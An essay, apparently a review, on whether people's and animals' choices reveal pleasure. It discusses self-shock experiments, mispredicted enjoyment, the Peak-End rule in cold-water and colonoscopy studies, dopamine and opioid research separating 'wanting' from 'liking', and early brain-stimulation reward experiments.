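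Eder and colleagues tested Wilson's explanation in four experiments. They adjusted the shocks until each participant found them slightly painful. In the first experiment, they offered four buttons, which gave the familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. Of the 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves, and most of those used all four buttons, although people who only wanted a distraction from thinking should have chosen the weakest shock.

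In the third experiment, one of the buttons did nothing. Pressing it would have been a painless distraction, but 88 per cent of the participants still gave themselves shocks. In the fourth, which had a single button, the experimenters helped some participants think about pleasant things and others about unpleasant things. The unpleasant thoughts made the wait less pleasant, but the share of participants who shocked themselves did not differ significantly between the groups. This null result is weak evidence, because each group had only about 30 people.

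In the two experiments that recorded the timing, participants pressed most often in the first few minutes and less often as the wait went on, which counts against the obvious explanation, boredom. Many later said they had been curious, for example because they wanted to know how two shocks would differ or suspected that the apparatus did not work as described. Some of the heaviest users may have been testing how much they could stand.

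The experimental evidence for curiosity is less convincing than these explanations. In the second experiment, participants tried all four buttons before the wait began, which should have satisfied some of their curiosity. During the wait, 79.7 per cent shocked themselves, compared with 88.6 per cent in the first experiment. Eder and colleagues report this fall as statistically significant (p = 0.026, one-tailed), but their result matches a calculation that treats 88.6 per cent as an exactly known rate, when it was an estimate from 70 people. Allowing for sampling error in both experiments gives a p-value of about 0.08, or about 0.13 with the continuity correction they mention, so the fall could easily be chance. The median number of shocks per person also rose from 10 to 22, which is hard to explain if people were less curious.

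Participants in the first experiment rated the waiting period as slightly pleasant on average, at 0.89 on a scale from −4 to +4, so many seem to have interrupted a mildly pleasant wait with something mildly painful. That is closer to a real counterexample than Wilson's experiment, but nobody measured how participants felt in the seconds around each shock. A shock could hurt and still make the next half-minute better overall, because satisfying one's curiosity can be pleasant and, as Eder and colleagues suggest, the shocks may have been more entertaining than thinking.

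The experiments show more clearly why counting presses can mislead. In the second experiment, one participant pressed the buttons 605 times in 15 minutes, or about 40 times a minute. Olds graded a brain site as "mild" if a rat pressed once every ten seconds. This participant pressed nearly seven times as fast, for shocks that the experimenters had adjusted to be slightly painful. A happy-button measurement would place those shocks fairly high on the scale of pleasure.

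### Predicting enjoyment

Even people who aim at pleasure can be wrong about what they will enjoy. Kahneman and colleagues describe two experiments in which participants could not predict how their taste for ice cream, low-fat yoghurt or music would change over a week of repeatedly eating or listening to it. Kahneman and colleagues also point out that people tend to judge a lasting state by imagining the change into it. When asked how happy a paraplegic is, for example, people may picture the accident and its immediate aftermath, and forget that people partly get used to their circumstances.

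Comparing options can cause another kind of error. Time's *Can You Predict Happiness* describes experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert brought Harvard students into a room with crisps and either chocolate or sardines. One group predicted how much they would enjoy the crisps compared with the other food, and another group ate both. The other food made no difference to how much people enjoyed the crisps. People can easily keep comparing the crisps with the chocolate while imagining them, but they mostly pay attention to the crisps while eating them.

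A student who exaggerates how much better chocolate is than crisps will still choose correctly. She is more likely to choose the wrong option when each is better in a different way, because she may exaggerate one difference more than the other. Hsee and Zhang (2004) give the example of a tedious job that pays $70,000 and an interesting one that pays $60,000. Someone may choose the tedious job although the interesting one would make her happier overall. The extra $10,000 is conspicuous when she compares the offers. After she takes the job, she no longer sees the two salaries side by side, but she still has to do the tedious work.

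People can also mispredict what they will want. *Predicting Hunger*, a paper about how appetite and delay affect choice, describes an experiment in which people could have either a chocolate bar or the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before attempting the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already attempted the quiz and become curious. The first group seem to have underestimated how strongly curiosity would motivate them. The experiment does not show which option they would have enjoyed more, since a person can be desperate for an answer and then find it dull.

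### Remembering a painful minute

Experience doesn't always correct such errors. Someone who has tried both options no longer has to imagine them, but her memory can mislead her too, as Kahneman and others showed in an experiment published in 1993.

In one trial, participants kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they kept the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and then for 30 more seconds while the experimenter gradually warmed the water to 15°C without telling them. Half the participants had the short trial first. Seven minutes after the second trial, they learned that they would have to repeat one of the two and could choose which. Of 32 participants, 69 per cent chose the longer trial, as did 65 per cent of the 37 new participants in a repeat of the experiment.

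Participants in the main experiment also recorded their pain continuously on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, the pain fell noticeably during the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of these chose the longer trial. Of the 11 whose pain did not fall much, only five chose it.

It takes only simple addition to see why the longer trial was worse. Let p(t) be the pain at t seconds. The first minute was the same in both trials, so the difference in total pain comes entirely from the last 30 seconds:

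total pain (long) − total pain (short) = ∫₆₀⁹⁰ p(t) dt.

This is greater than zero if the water still hurts at all. To put rough numbers on it, suppose that the pain stayed at 8.5 for the whole first minute and then fell steadily to 4.4. The totals, in points of pain multiplied by seconds, are:

short trial: 60 × 8.5 = 510

long trial: 510 + 30 × (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 703.5

The long trial contains about 38 per cent more pain. But according to Kahneman and colleagues, people do not remember an episode by adding up its moments. Their memory is closer to an average of the worst moment and the end, which they call the Peak-End rule:

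short trial: (8.5 + 8.5)/2 = 8.5

long trial: (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45

The long trial therefore leaves a milder memory even though it contains all the pain of the short trial and more. The rule also fits the 11 participants whose pain did not fall much. Their two averages were nearly equal, and they split almost evenly between the trials.

Participants just chose the trial whose memory they disliked less. Most of them could say which trial was longer, so they had not simply forgotten the durations. They all pulled their hands out as soon as they could, so they did not want to endure more pain. Pleasure or relief at the end does not explain the choice either, because none of them described the last half-minute as pleasurable and the relief afterwards was stronger after the short trial.

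A similar experiment with unpleasant noise had the same result. People heard a noise at 78 decibels for ten seconds, and then the same noise followed by four more seconds at 66 decibels. They tended to choose the longer noise to hear again, and they kept making such choices over ten decisions, so practice did not correct the error.

A direct comparison did correct this mistake. When Kahneman and a colleague asked people to choose between descriptions of a long and a short trial, almost everyone chose the short one. But while comparing two cold-water trials side by side helps people notice that one contains extra pain, comparing two audio systems that way may draw their attention to the wattage. This makes it difficult to give general advice about when to trust a choice.

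### The colonoscopy studies

Redelmeier and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in a hospital in Toronto. Patients reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and later rated the total amount of pain. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes, so some were much longer than others. Duration had almost no relation to the later ratings (a correlation of 0.03), whereas the average discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted them quite well (0.67). Duration also had almost no relation to whether patients said they would rather have another colonoscopy or a barium enema, a different bowel examination.

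Those patients differed from one another in many ways, so Redelmeier and Kahneman also ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before it. The patients did not know about the change. As the Peak-End rule predicts, those who had the longer procedure rated it significantly better afterwards.

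The trial is good evidence that a milder ending improves the memory of a real medical procedure, but patients' ratings are not choices. The cold-water and noise experiments show that people will repeat an episode with a better ending, but the discomfort was brief and had no medical purpose. A patient deciding whether to have another colonoscopy may also consider cancer, the cost or a day off work. Kahneman and colleagues call their findings illustrative because they come from a narrow range of situations. The episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant moments with unpleasant ones.

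### Reasons to choose the better memory

Someone could reasonably choose a longer trial for the sake of a better memory. The pain of a colonoscopy is soon over, but the patient may remember it for years. If a milder memory also makes her willing to return for an examination she needs, an extra minute of slight discomfort is worth enduring. Kahneman and colleagues accept that the people in their experiments may have been maximising remembered utility, even though they failed to maximise experienced utility.

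Remembering an experience can also be pleasant or unpleasant, and Kahneman and colleagues' method of adding up moments can include those later moments. One of their examples of an extended outcome is a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow. A hard day on a mountain might therefore bring more total pleasure than a day on the beach, if the climber enjoys telling the story for the next 20 years. In that case, an observer who counted only the day itself would wrongly conclude that she had chosen the less pleasant option.

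The cold-water choices are harder to defend this way. On the rough figures above, the extra half-minute added 193.5 units of pain, measured in points multiplied by seconds. To make up for that, the milder memory would have to spare a participant at least as much distress later. Nobody measured this, but the memory of a cold hand probably troubles few people for long. And if participants had thought the better memory was worth the extra pain, it would be odd that people chose the short trial when they compared the two directly.

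Another reply is that adding up moments is the wrong way to judge an episode. Kahneman and colleagues' theory implies that the order of the moments makes no difference to the total, so a holiday that begins with a quarrel and ends in delight is exactly as good as one with the same feelings in reverse order. Many people would prefer the first, and not only because they would remember it more fondly. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the effects of order should already be part of how each moment feels. For example, a walk after a reconciliation is more pleasant than the same walk before a quarrel. This answers part of the objection well, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that a happy ending can make the whole episode better without making any moment in it feel better.

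The objection is stronger against some results than others. To say that the long cold-water trial was worse, we need to assume only that adding pain to an episode does not make it less painful overall. Someone who believes that order matters can still accept that assumption.

Comparing two colonoscopies is more difficult. Kahneman and colleagues show the pain records of two patients, A and B. Most observers judge that B had the worse experience, but A remembered the procedure as worse than B did, as the Peak-End rule predicts, because A was in much more pain at the end. Neither record is the other with more pain added. Before we can add up the pain and conclude that B suffered more, we have to decide how many minutes of mild pain are as bad as one minute of severe pain. The patients' ratings settle this only if the steps on the pain scale are equal, so that two minutes at four are as bad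 as one minute at eight.

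## How wanting and liking are told apart

The people who put their hands in cold water could report how much it hurt, so Kahneman and colleagues could compare their choices with their pain. A rat can't give a rating, and if a researcher measures how rewarding sugar is to a rat only by how hard it works for the sugar, the researcher can't tell wanting from liking. A rat that starts pressing a lever for sugar more often may be enjoying the sugar more, or it may only be more strongly drawn to it.

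Some scientists accept that choice shows pleasure and define their terms accordingly. In *Pleasures of the brain*, Berridge (2003) discusses the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who defines a reward as anything an animal will work for and positive emotion as the state that rewards produce. This definition is simple and objective, but Berridge points out that an animal may also work for something because it ends an unpleasant state, and that some treatments may strengthen a habit without producing any feeling. An animal can also enjoy a taste that it did nothing to get.

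Measuring how eagerly a rat eats doesn't help much in telling wanting from liking, because eating is itself something the rat chooses to do. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) cites experiments with drugs that suppress dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other. Rats given these drugs lick at a spout of sugar water much as they would if it were diluted, but their facial reactions to sugar in the mouth stay the same. An observer who saw only the licking would probably conclude that the sugar had become less pleasant.

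### Reading a rat's face

Those facial reactions are the basis of taste reactivity, a way of measuring "liking" that does not depend on choice. The experimenter implants a fine tube that opens inside the rat's mouth, and later uses it to deliver a solution of sugar, bitter quinine or something else. The experimenter controls which taste arrives, when, how much and for how long, so the rat doesn't have to approach or press anything. Researchers film the rat's face and later count particular movements in the recording.

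Sugar makes a rat stick its tongue out rhythmically and lick the sides of its lips, and researchers score these movements as "liking". Quinine makes it gape and shake its head and forelimbs, which they score as "disgust". If a rat makes twice as many "liking" movements in response to the same sugar solution after an injection, the researchers infer that the injection increased its "liking" for the sugar.

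Human babies react in much the same way on their first day of life. A sweet taste makes them smack their lips, stick out their tongues rhythmically, relax the muscles in the middle of the face and, very occasionally, smile. A bitter taste makes them gape, wrinkle their brows and noses, flail their hands and shake their heads. Chimpanzees, orangutans and gorillas make very similar faces, though when a chimpanzee raises the corners of its mouth at something sweet, its eyes never crinkle as a happy person's do. Monkeys lack the movements of the middle face, partly because their facial muscles differ, but they share almost all the others. According to Berridge, the more closely a species is related to humans, the more its expressions resemble ours. Even in rats, the timing of the movements follows the same rule as in primates once researchers allow for body size, which suggests a common evolutionary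 origin.

The tongue movements don't correspond to particular tastes, which is one reason to doubt that they are just a reflex to sugar. Mildly salty water can produce the same positive reaction as mildly sweet water, and sour, very salty and bitter solutions all produce similar negative ones. Someone watching a baby's face could therefore tell whether it liked a taste, but not which taste it was.

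The same taste can also produce different reactions. Rats react differently to sugar when hungry than when full, and a rat that has learned to dislike a sweet taste gapes at it as if it were bitter. The basic circuit for the movements is in the brainstem, but the forebrain controls it. Damage to the back of the ventral pallidum, a small structure deep in the forebrain, makes rats gape and shake their heads at sugar. So the movements seem to depend on how good a taste is for the rat at that moment, and not just on what is in the solution, though this leaves open whether the rat feels anything.

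### Removing dopamine and adding it

In 1980 the neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine connections are where sensations turn into pleasure. The best-known candidates were neurons that run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the forebrain, and to several related areas. If Wise was right, a rat without dopamine should stop enjoying sugar.

Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they too believed dopamine produced pleasure, until taste reactivity experiments surprised them. Drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change rats' "liking" reactions to sweet tastes. Researchers then used a nerve poison to remove 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring dorsal striatum. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they showed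 normal "liking" reactions when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths.

A finding of no change is convincing only if the measure could have changed, and two results show that it could. The rats without dopamine gaped at a sweet taste after they were trained to dislike it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine also increased their "liking" reactions to another sweet taste.

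The rats' failure to eat is harder to interpret. Dopamine is also important for movement, so a rat that never goes to its food might want it but be unable to start moving. Experiments that raise dopamine help with this problem. Mutant mice with unusually high dopamine do better than normal mice at running down an alley towards a reward. Rats with extra dopamine activity in the nucleus accumbens work harder for sugar when they come across a cue for it. Berridge and Kringelbach report that raising dopamine does not increase "liking" reactions to sweetness in these experiments. The rats' extra effort peaks when the cue appears, which a general increase in activity does not easily explain.

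### Small places where opioids increase "liking"

Opioids, a family of chemicals that includes morphine and some of the brain's own signalling chemicals, can increase "liking", but only in certain parts of the brain. To find these places, researchers inject a tiny amount of an opioid drug into one point in a rat's brain, put sugar in its mouth and count its "liking" reactions. The places where these reactions increase are called hedonic hotspots. One is in the front upper part of the shell, or outer region, of the nucleus accumbens. It occupies about one cubic millimetre of a structure of nearly ten. An opioid injection there at least doubles the number of "liking" reactions to sugar.

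At the back of the shell, the same kind of injection cuts "liking" reactions to about half their normal level. But when the drug acts on mu opioid receptors, it raises the rats' motivation to eat just as strongly as it does in the hotspot.

| What researchers do | Pursuit or eating | "Liking" reactions to sweetness |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy nearly all dopamine in the striatum | Stops | No change |
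| Raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens | Increases | No change |
| Inject a mu opioid drug into the hotspot at the front of the shell | Increases | At least double |
| Inject a mu opioid drug at the back of the shell | Increases as much | Fall by about half |

Measuring pleasure by appetite would therefore give the two opioid injections equal ratings, although they had opposite effects on "liking". In another behavioural test, the rats' choice of where to spend time did match their facial reactions. They learned to prefer a place where they had received an opioid in the hotspot, but not one where they had received it elsewhere in the shell.

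The back of the ventral pallidum contains another hotspot, where opioid injections more than double "liking" reactions. Blocking opioid activity in either this hotspot or the one in the nucleus accumbens prevents an injection into the other from increasing "liking". Rats with damage to the nucleus accumbens still react normally to sugar, but rats with damage to the pallidal hotspot react to it with "disgust". The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens can apparently increase the pleasure of a taste without being necessary for ordinary pleasure.

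### The rat and the shock rod

In all these experiments, the rats pursued food, which they liked to some extent. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, tried to make rats pursue something that hurt them.

The researchers worked on the central nucleus of the amygdala, part of a system that makes rewards and threats motivating. They injected a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that laser light from an implanted optic fibre would make the infected neurons fire. Control rats received the same laser light, but their virus lacked the gene.

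Some of the rats could poke their noses into one hole for sugar and another for intravenous cocaine. Control rats chose them about equally. By the fourth day, the experimental rats chose the reward paired with the laser 87 per cent of the time. The experimenters could make a rat prefer either reward by pairing it with the laser.

Other rats went into a chamber where a metal rod, nine centimetres long and wrapped in electrified wire, stuck out from the wall. Touching it gave a shock of 0.2 to 0.5 milliamperes. The laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod, but nothing forced the rat to go there. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could for the rest of the 20-minute session. Most also kicked bedding towards it, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat.

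The experimental rats touched the rod an average of five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. Each shock made them flinch and pull back, as it did the control rats. But within seconds or minutes they returned and hovered over the rod, sniffing it. About two-thirds of them nibbled or chewed it on any given day, although this often shocked them in the mouth.

Warlow and colleagues then put an opaque block across the chamber, so that a rat had to climb over it to reach the rod. All five experimental rats in this test did so, about five times each in 15 minutes, while control rats climbed over once or not at all. In a different chamber, without the rod, rats could poke their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod. The experimental rats did this more than three times as often as they did for a sound from their home cage.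 When the experimenters left the laser off for a session, the rats touched the rod at least once, but after the first shock they almost entirely stopped chewing it and began to kick bedding at it.

Warlow and colleagues tested whether the rats put up with the shocks because the laser felt good. They let rats earn the laser by itself by touching an empty metal spout, and only 7 of 29 worked for it consistently. Four of these seven had been in the shock-rod experiment. They had been no more attracted to the rod than the other rats there, though the keenest three had chewed it for longer. The laser also did not make rats more interested in a wooden block or in a nearly identical rod that gave no shocks.

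### A second experiment with the rod

In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the experiment and found a larger effect. Over three days, the experimental rats received about 14 shocks per session, compared with fewer than two for the control rats, even though the experimenters removed any rat that reached 20. The effect was just as large when the laser excited only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor. When an obstacle was in the way, the rats climbed over it and took a shock 10 to 12 times per session.

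This time, however, about 60 per cent of the experimental rats worked for the laser alone, and some earned it more than 1,000 times in half an hour, which makes it harder to rule out that the laser felt good. Nguyen and Berridge reply that rats which would not work for the laser were almost as attracted to the rod. Among rats given the original, unselective stimulation, those that would not work for the laser received 14.5 shocks per session, and those that did received 16.9. The rats could also have had the laser without any shocks by staying close to the rod and not touching it, but none did.

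The last point is weaker than it looks. The rats spent between a third and nearly half of the session within two centimetres of the rod, with the laser on, and received only about 14 brief shocks. They therefore got a lot of laser stimulation for each shock, and some of the shocks may have been accidents.

The comparison with the harmless rod is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and Berridge argue that the shocks add to the rod's attraction, because rats given the laser touched a harmless rod no more often than control rats did. But the rats given the laser touched the harmless rod 18 to 20 times, more often than they touched the electrified one. The control rats showed a much bigger difference, touching the harmless rod about 26 times and the electrified one fewer than twice. On these counts alone, the laser may only have stopped the shocks from putting the rats off. However, the limit of 20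 shocks makes an exact comparison difficult. The climbing, the chewing and the work for the sound are better evidence that the electrified rod had become attractive.

The laser might also have dulled the pain, since the central amygdala helps to regulate it. Warlow and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the rats that chewed most eagerly may have felt less pain in the mouth. But the rats still flinched. They also froze for longer at a tone that predicted an unavoidable foot shock when the tone was paired with the same stimulation, whereas a painkiller should make them freeze less.

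Warlow and colleagues suggest that this may be the strongest demonstration so far of "wanting" in the complete absence of "liking". An earlier experiment partly supports them, because stimulating the central amygdala made rats pursue sugar more without increasing their "liking" reactions to it. But nobody scored "liking" reactions to the rod. The rats' flinching suggests that the shocks hurt, but something else about being near the rod could still have felt good. Warlow and colleagues also distinguish wanting an object that causes pain from wanting the pain itself. The rats sometimes held back a paw as if to avoid a shock, so they may have wanted only the rod.

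The experiments are most relevant to the fourth premise of the argument from choice to pleasure, that a prediction of pleasure drove the action. A rat climbing the obstacle for the tenth time has had plenty of chances to learn what is on the other side. If it expects a shock and no pleasure but goes anyway, the fourth premise is false for that rat. The laser may instead make it expect something good each time, in which case the third premise, about predicting correctly, fails. In both cases, an observer who took visits to the rod as a sign of pleasure would be wrong, unless the laser itself felt good. The experiments make a good case that a mammal can repeatedly choose what it doesn't enjoy, but they don't measure how often people do so when choosing crisps.

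### What people say about wanting and liking

People can rate how much they want something and how much they like it, so researchers can look for the same separation without relying on facial expressions. Parkinson's disease destroys much of the brain's dopamine. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which patients gave normal liking ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about these and other rewards. In other studies, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted cocaine, but not how much they said they liked it.

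Raising dopamine has produced a similar pattern. Levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, did not increase ratings of pleasure in an experiment that Berridge and Kringelbach cite. When people take amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge in the nucleus accumbens is only weakly related to how much they say they like the drug, and more closely related to how much they say they want it. Some patients with Parkinson's disease who take high doses of drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors develop compulsions to gamble, shop or pursue a hobby, but they do not typically report intense pleasure.

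These results agree with those from rats, but the patients' compulsions are the weakest evidence among them, because a person who gambles all night without reporting intense pleasure may still be enjoying it moderately. To show that the drug increased only wanting, researchers would need pleasure ratings for the same activity with and without the drug.

Another experiment shows that people can choose something without being able to report any pleasure from it. Fischman and Foltin let cocaine users press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose was too low to produce any feeling the users could detect, or any measurable change in the heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

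Robinson and Berridge take this as a case of "wanting" without conscious desire or conscious pleasure. It undermines the choice heuristic, since an observer would infer a pleasure that the users said they did not have. But it doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking", because the cocaine may have caused an unfelt "liking" reaction that guided the presses. Berridge and Kringelbach cite the same work as evidence that such reactions occur.

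### Dopamine and the enjoyment of music

Some evidence does link dopamine to enjoyment. Ferreri and colleagues (2019) found that levodopa increased people's responses to music, while risperidone, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, reduced them. The review *Ventral tegmental area dopaminergic action in music therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder* concludes that dopamine plays a causal role in musical pleasure. A 2026 review, *The therapeutic use of music for chronic pain*, reports that levodopa increases both hedonic and motivational responses to music. If dopamine affected only wanting, the hedonic responses should have stayed the same.

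Brain scans also link dopamine to pleasure. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens is most prominent at moments of peak pleasure in a piece of music, while release in the caudate is more prominent during the anticipation of those moments. These scans show only that dopamine and pleasure occur together, so the drug experiment is the more serious challenge.

Four years before Ferreri and colleagues' experiment, Berridge and Kringelbach considered why cocaine feels so good if dopamine doesn't cause pleasure. They gave two possible answers that could also apply to music. Drugs that raise dopamine may also cause the brain to release its own opioids, which produce the pleasure. Or people may partly mistake strong "wanting" for pleasure, so that when everything around them seems more attractive and engaging, they describe this as euphoria.

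The opioid explanation is fairly easy to test. If it is right, levodopa should no longer make music more enjoyable when people also take a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The other explanation, that the ratings of pleasure are mistaken, risks making the theory impossible to refute. When dopamine drugs leave these ratings unchanged, the ratings count as evidence that dopamine doesn't affect liking, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as mistakes whenever they change. Using this explanation would require an independent way to tell which ratings are mistaken.

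It is also possible that dopamine contributes to the pleasure of music but not of sugar. Most of the evidence that dopamine is unnecessary for "liking" comes from sweet tastes. Berridge and Kringelbach think that findings about food may apply to many other pleasures, because food, sex, drugs, music and friendship activate largely overlapping regions in brain scans. But they acknowledge that scans can miss small or fast differences between neighbouring groups of neurons.

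### Whether a licking rat feels pleasure

A more basic objection to the animal experiments is that a rat could lick its lips and feel nothing. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that the only reliable way to find out about it is to ask. He thinks babies can react "emotionally" long before they can feel emotion, and that animals probably react without feeling too. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes and disputes LeDoux's views. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that dogs don't feel anger because they lack the human concepts needed to construct it.

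Berridge replies that LeDoux applies a double standard. We have no proof of what other adults feel either, and we accept their reports because we assume they are like us. He adds that talk is not a reliable sign of feeling, since a computer program may soon speak convincingly about enjoying a sunset. His argument is a good reason not to rule out feelings in rats, but it doesn't show that tongue movements measure those feelings.

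He also argues that emotional reactions can occur without feelings even in people. In one experiment, researchers showed thirsty participants happy, angry or neutral faces, too briefly for them to notice. The faces did not change how participants rated their mood. But those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who had seen neutral ones, and were willing to pay more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect. If he is right, researchers can study "liking" in rats without first deciding whether rats are conscious.

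But the argument makes "liking" weaker evidence of felt pleasure, which is what the choice heuristic is about. If people can have the reaction without feeling anything, so can rats. Rats can make the positive movements after surgeons have cut the brainstem off from the whole forebrain, and few people would be confident that a rat in that condition is enjoying its sugar.

Finding another reaction that changes along with the facial ones would strengthen the link. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp suggested the high-pitched chirps that rats make when they play or are tickled, which he compared to laughter. But rats also make these sounds when they invade another rat's territory, so Berridge hesitates to treat them as a sign of joy.

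A better reason to trust the faces is that they match what people say in the one case where researchers can compare the two. After a severe loss of dopamine, rats still react normally to sugar, and patients with Parkinson's disease still give sweet tastes normal ratings. That is what we would expect if "liking" reactions usually go with felt pleasure. The comparison supports the claim that sweet tastes can remain pleasant without much dopamine. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for the hotspots, because they cannot ethically inject opioids into healthy people's brains to see whether sugar tastes twice as good.

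### Where the disagreement is now

By the mid-1990s, Wise had given up the view that dopamine produces pleasure, and he later wrote that "pleasure is not a necessary correlate of dopamine elevations". Robinson and Berridge say that most neuroscientists who study emotion have also given up this view, but they name exceptions. In 2016, Nora Volkow and colleagues wrote that people with addictions no longer get the same euphoria from a drug because it releases less dopamine in their brains. George Koob and others still link a loss of dopamine function to a loss of drug pleasure.

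Much of the newest criticism concerns incentive-sensitisation theory, which Robinson and Berridge built on the distinction to explain addiction. According to the theory, repeated drug use can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system overreact to drug cues for months or years, so that "wanting" grows while liking stays the same or falls. Some critics think the theory fits stimulants such as cocaine but not opioids such as heroin, because they doubt that opioid use depends on dopamine in the way stimulant use does. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it fits both. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, also from 2026, calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it pays little attention to how people deal with frustration when seeking drugs. Someone could accept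 either criticism and still think wanting and liking are separate.

Research on learning offers a rival account of dopamine, in which it signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. The animal uses this signal to learn what to expect next time. Experiments often can't distinguish this from "wanting", because a cue becomes more attractive as an animal learns what it predicts. To separate the two, Berridge and Kringelbach suggest changing an animal's hunger or thirst, which can change how attractive a cue is without any new learning. Even if the learning account is right, an animal may work harder after a surge of dopamine because it has learned to expect more, rather than because the reward felt better.

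## What lever-pressing for brain stimulation measures

If an animal can pursue something without liking it, a rat that presses a lever thousands of times for brain stimulation may not be enjoying the stimulation. James Olds and Peter Milner discovered this lever-pressing at McGill University in 1953, while studying the reticular formation, a part of the brainstem that helps to control sleep and waking. Milner and another student thought that activity there might make an animal more likely to repeat what it had just done. But Shizgal recounts in *Brain Stimulation Reward* that their rats tended to avoid the parts of a maze where they had received the stimulation.

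One of Olds's rats did the opposite, apparently because its electrode had missed the reticular formation and was nearer the front of the brain. Olds put the rat in an enclosure about five feet square and stimulated it whenever it approached a particular corner. According to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, he more or less expected it to stay away, but it kept coming back. At first he thought it might be curious about the current, but then he found he could lead it in any direction by stimulating it whenever it took a step that way. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) reports that he went home and announced a discovery that "would not evaporate the next day".

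Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, then tested the effect in 15 rats with electrodes in various parts of the brain. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for psychology students, describes the procedure. Each day a rat spent three hours in a box with a lever that turned on the current, followed by half an hour with the current disconnected. The researchers divided this time into 30-second intervals and recorded the share in which the rat responded at least once. These are the results for five of the nine sites:

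| Electrode site | Number of rats | Intervals with a response, current on | Intervals with a response, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The rats with electrodes in the septal area of the forebrain spent most of their time responding, but largely stopped when the lever no longer delivered current. The two with electrodes in the medial geniculate responded only when the current was off, so the stimulation was probably punishing. Time spent responding shows where stimulation is rewarding better than how rewarding it is, because a rat that pressed once in 30 seconds got the same score as one that pressed 30 times.

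Olds and Milner's title refers to "positive reinforcement", not pleasure. But according to Shizgal, in *On the neural computation of utility*, the first press report, in the same year, announced the discovery of a "pleasure area". Olds's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* first appeared in Scientific American in 1956.

Part of the phrase's appeal came from a dispute about what reward is. A leading theory at the time held that reward is only the reduction of a drive such as hunger, and that strong stimulation of the nervous system drives and punishes an animal. Rats that worked to stimulate their own brains contradicted this theory. Olds thought they supported the older, hedonistic view that animals pursue pleasure as well as avoid pain. But the experiments showed only that something other than drive reduction can motivate an animal, and that could be wanting, in the technical sense, rather than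 pleasure.

### Painful grids and missed meals

Olds considered whether rats pressed the lever out of a compulsion caused by being in a small box. He trained hungry rats to run through a maze for stimulation and compared them with equally hungry rats that ran for food. By the end, the two groups ran equally fast. The rats running for stimulation also got faster on the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day. That run took them over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. They were evidently learning the route and remembering overnight that it was worth taking.

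In another experiment, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at another. The experimenters increased the shock to its feet until it stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did for food. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

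Rats also gave up food for stimulation. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy put rats in a chamber with the only food they would get that day and a lever that delivered strong stimulation. Some kept pressing the lever instead of eating, and starved themselves. Other researchers found that rats preferred stimulation to water even after a long time without a drink. One of Olds's rats pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed pressing at the same rate.

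The stimulation in these experiments was clearly not a weak reward. But an animal's willingness to suffer for an outcome mainly shows how strongly it pursues that outcome. People understandably took it as a sign of extreme pleasure, since few of us would starve for something we did not enjoy. Yet the rats that climbed over an obstacle to reach a shock rod also accepted pain, and the object they approached was what hurt them.

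### Why counting presses is misleading

The number of presses is a poor measure even of how rewarding the stimulation is, leaving aside how it feels. One reason is that a rat can only press so fast. Some rats pressed 10,000 times an hour, nearly three times a second, and a rat already pressing that fast can hardly press faster for a stronger current, even if it finds that current more rewarding.

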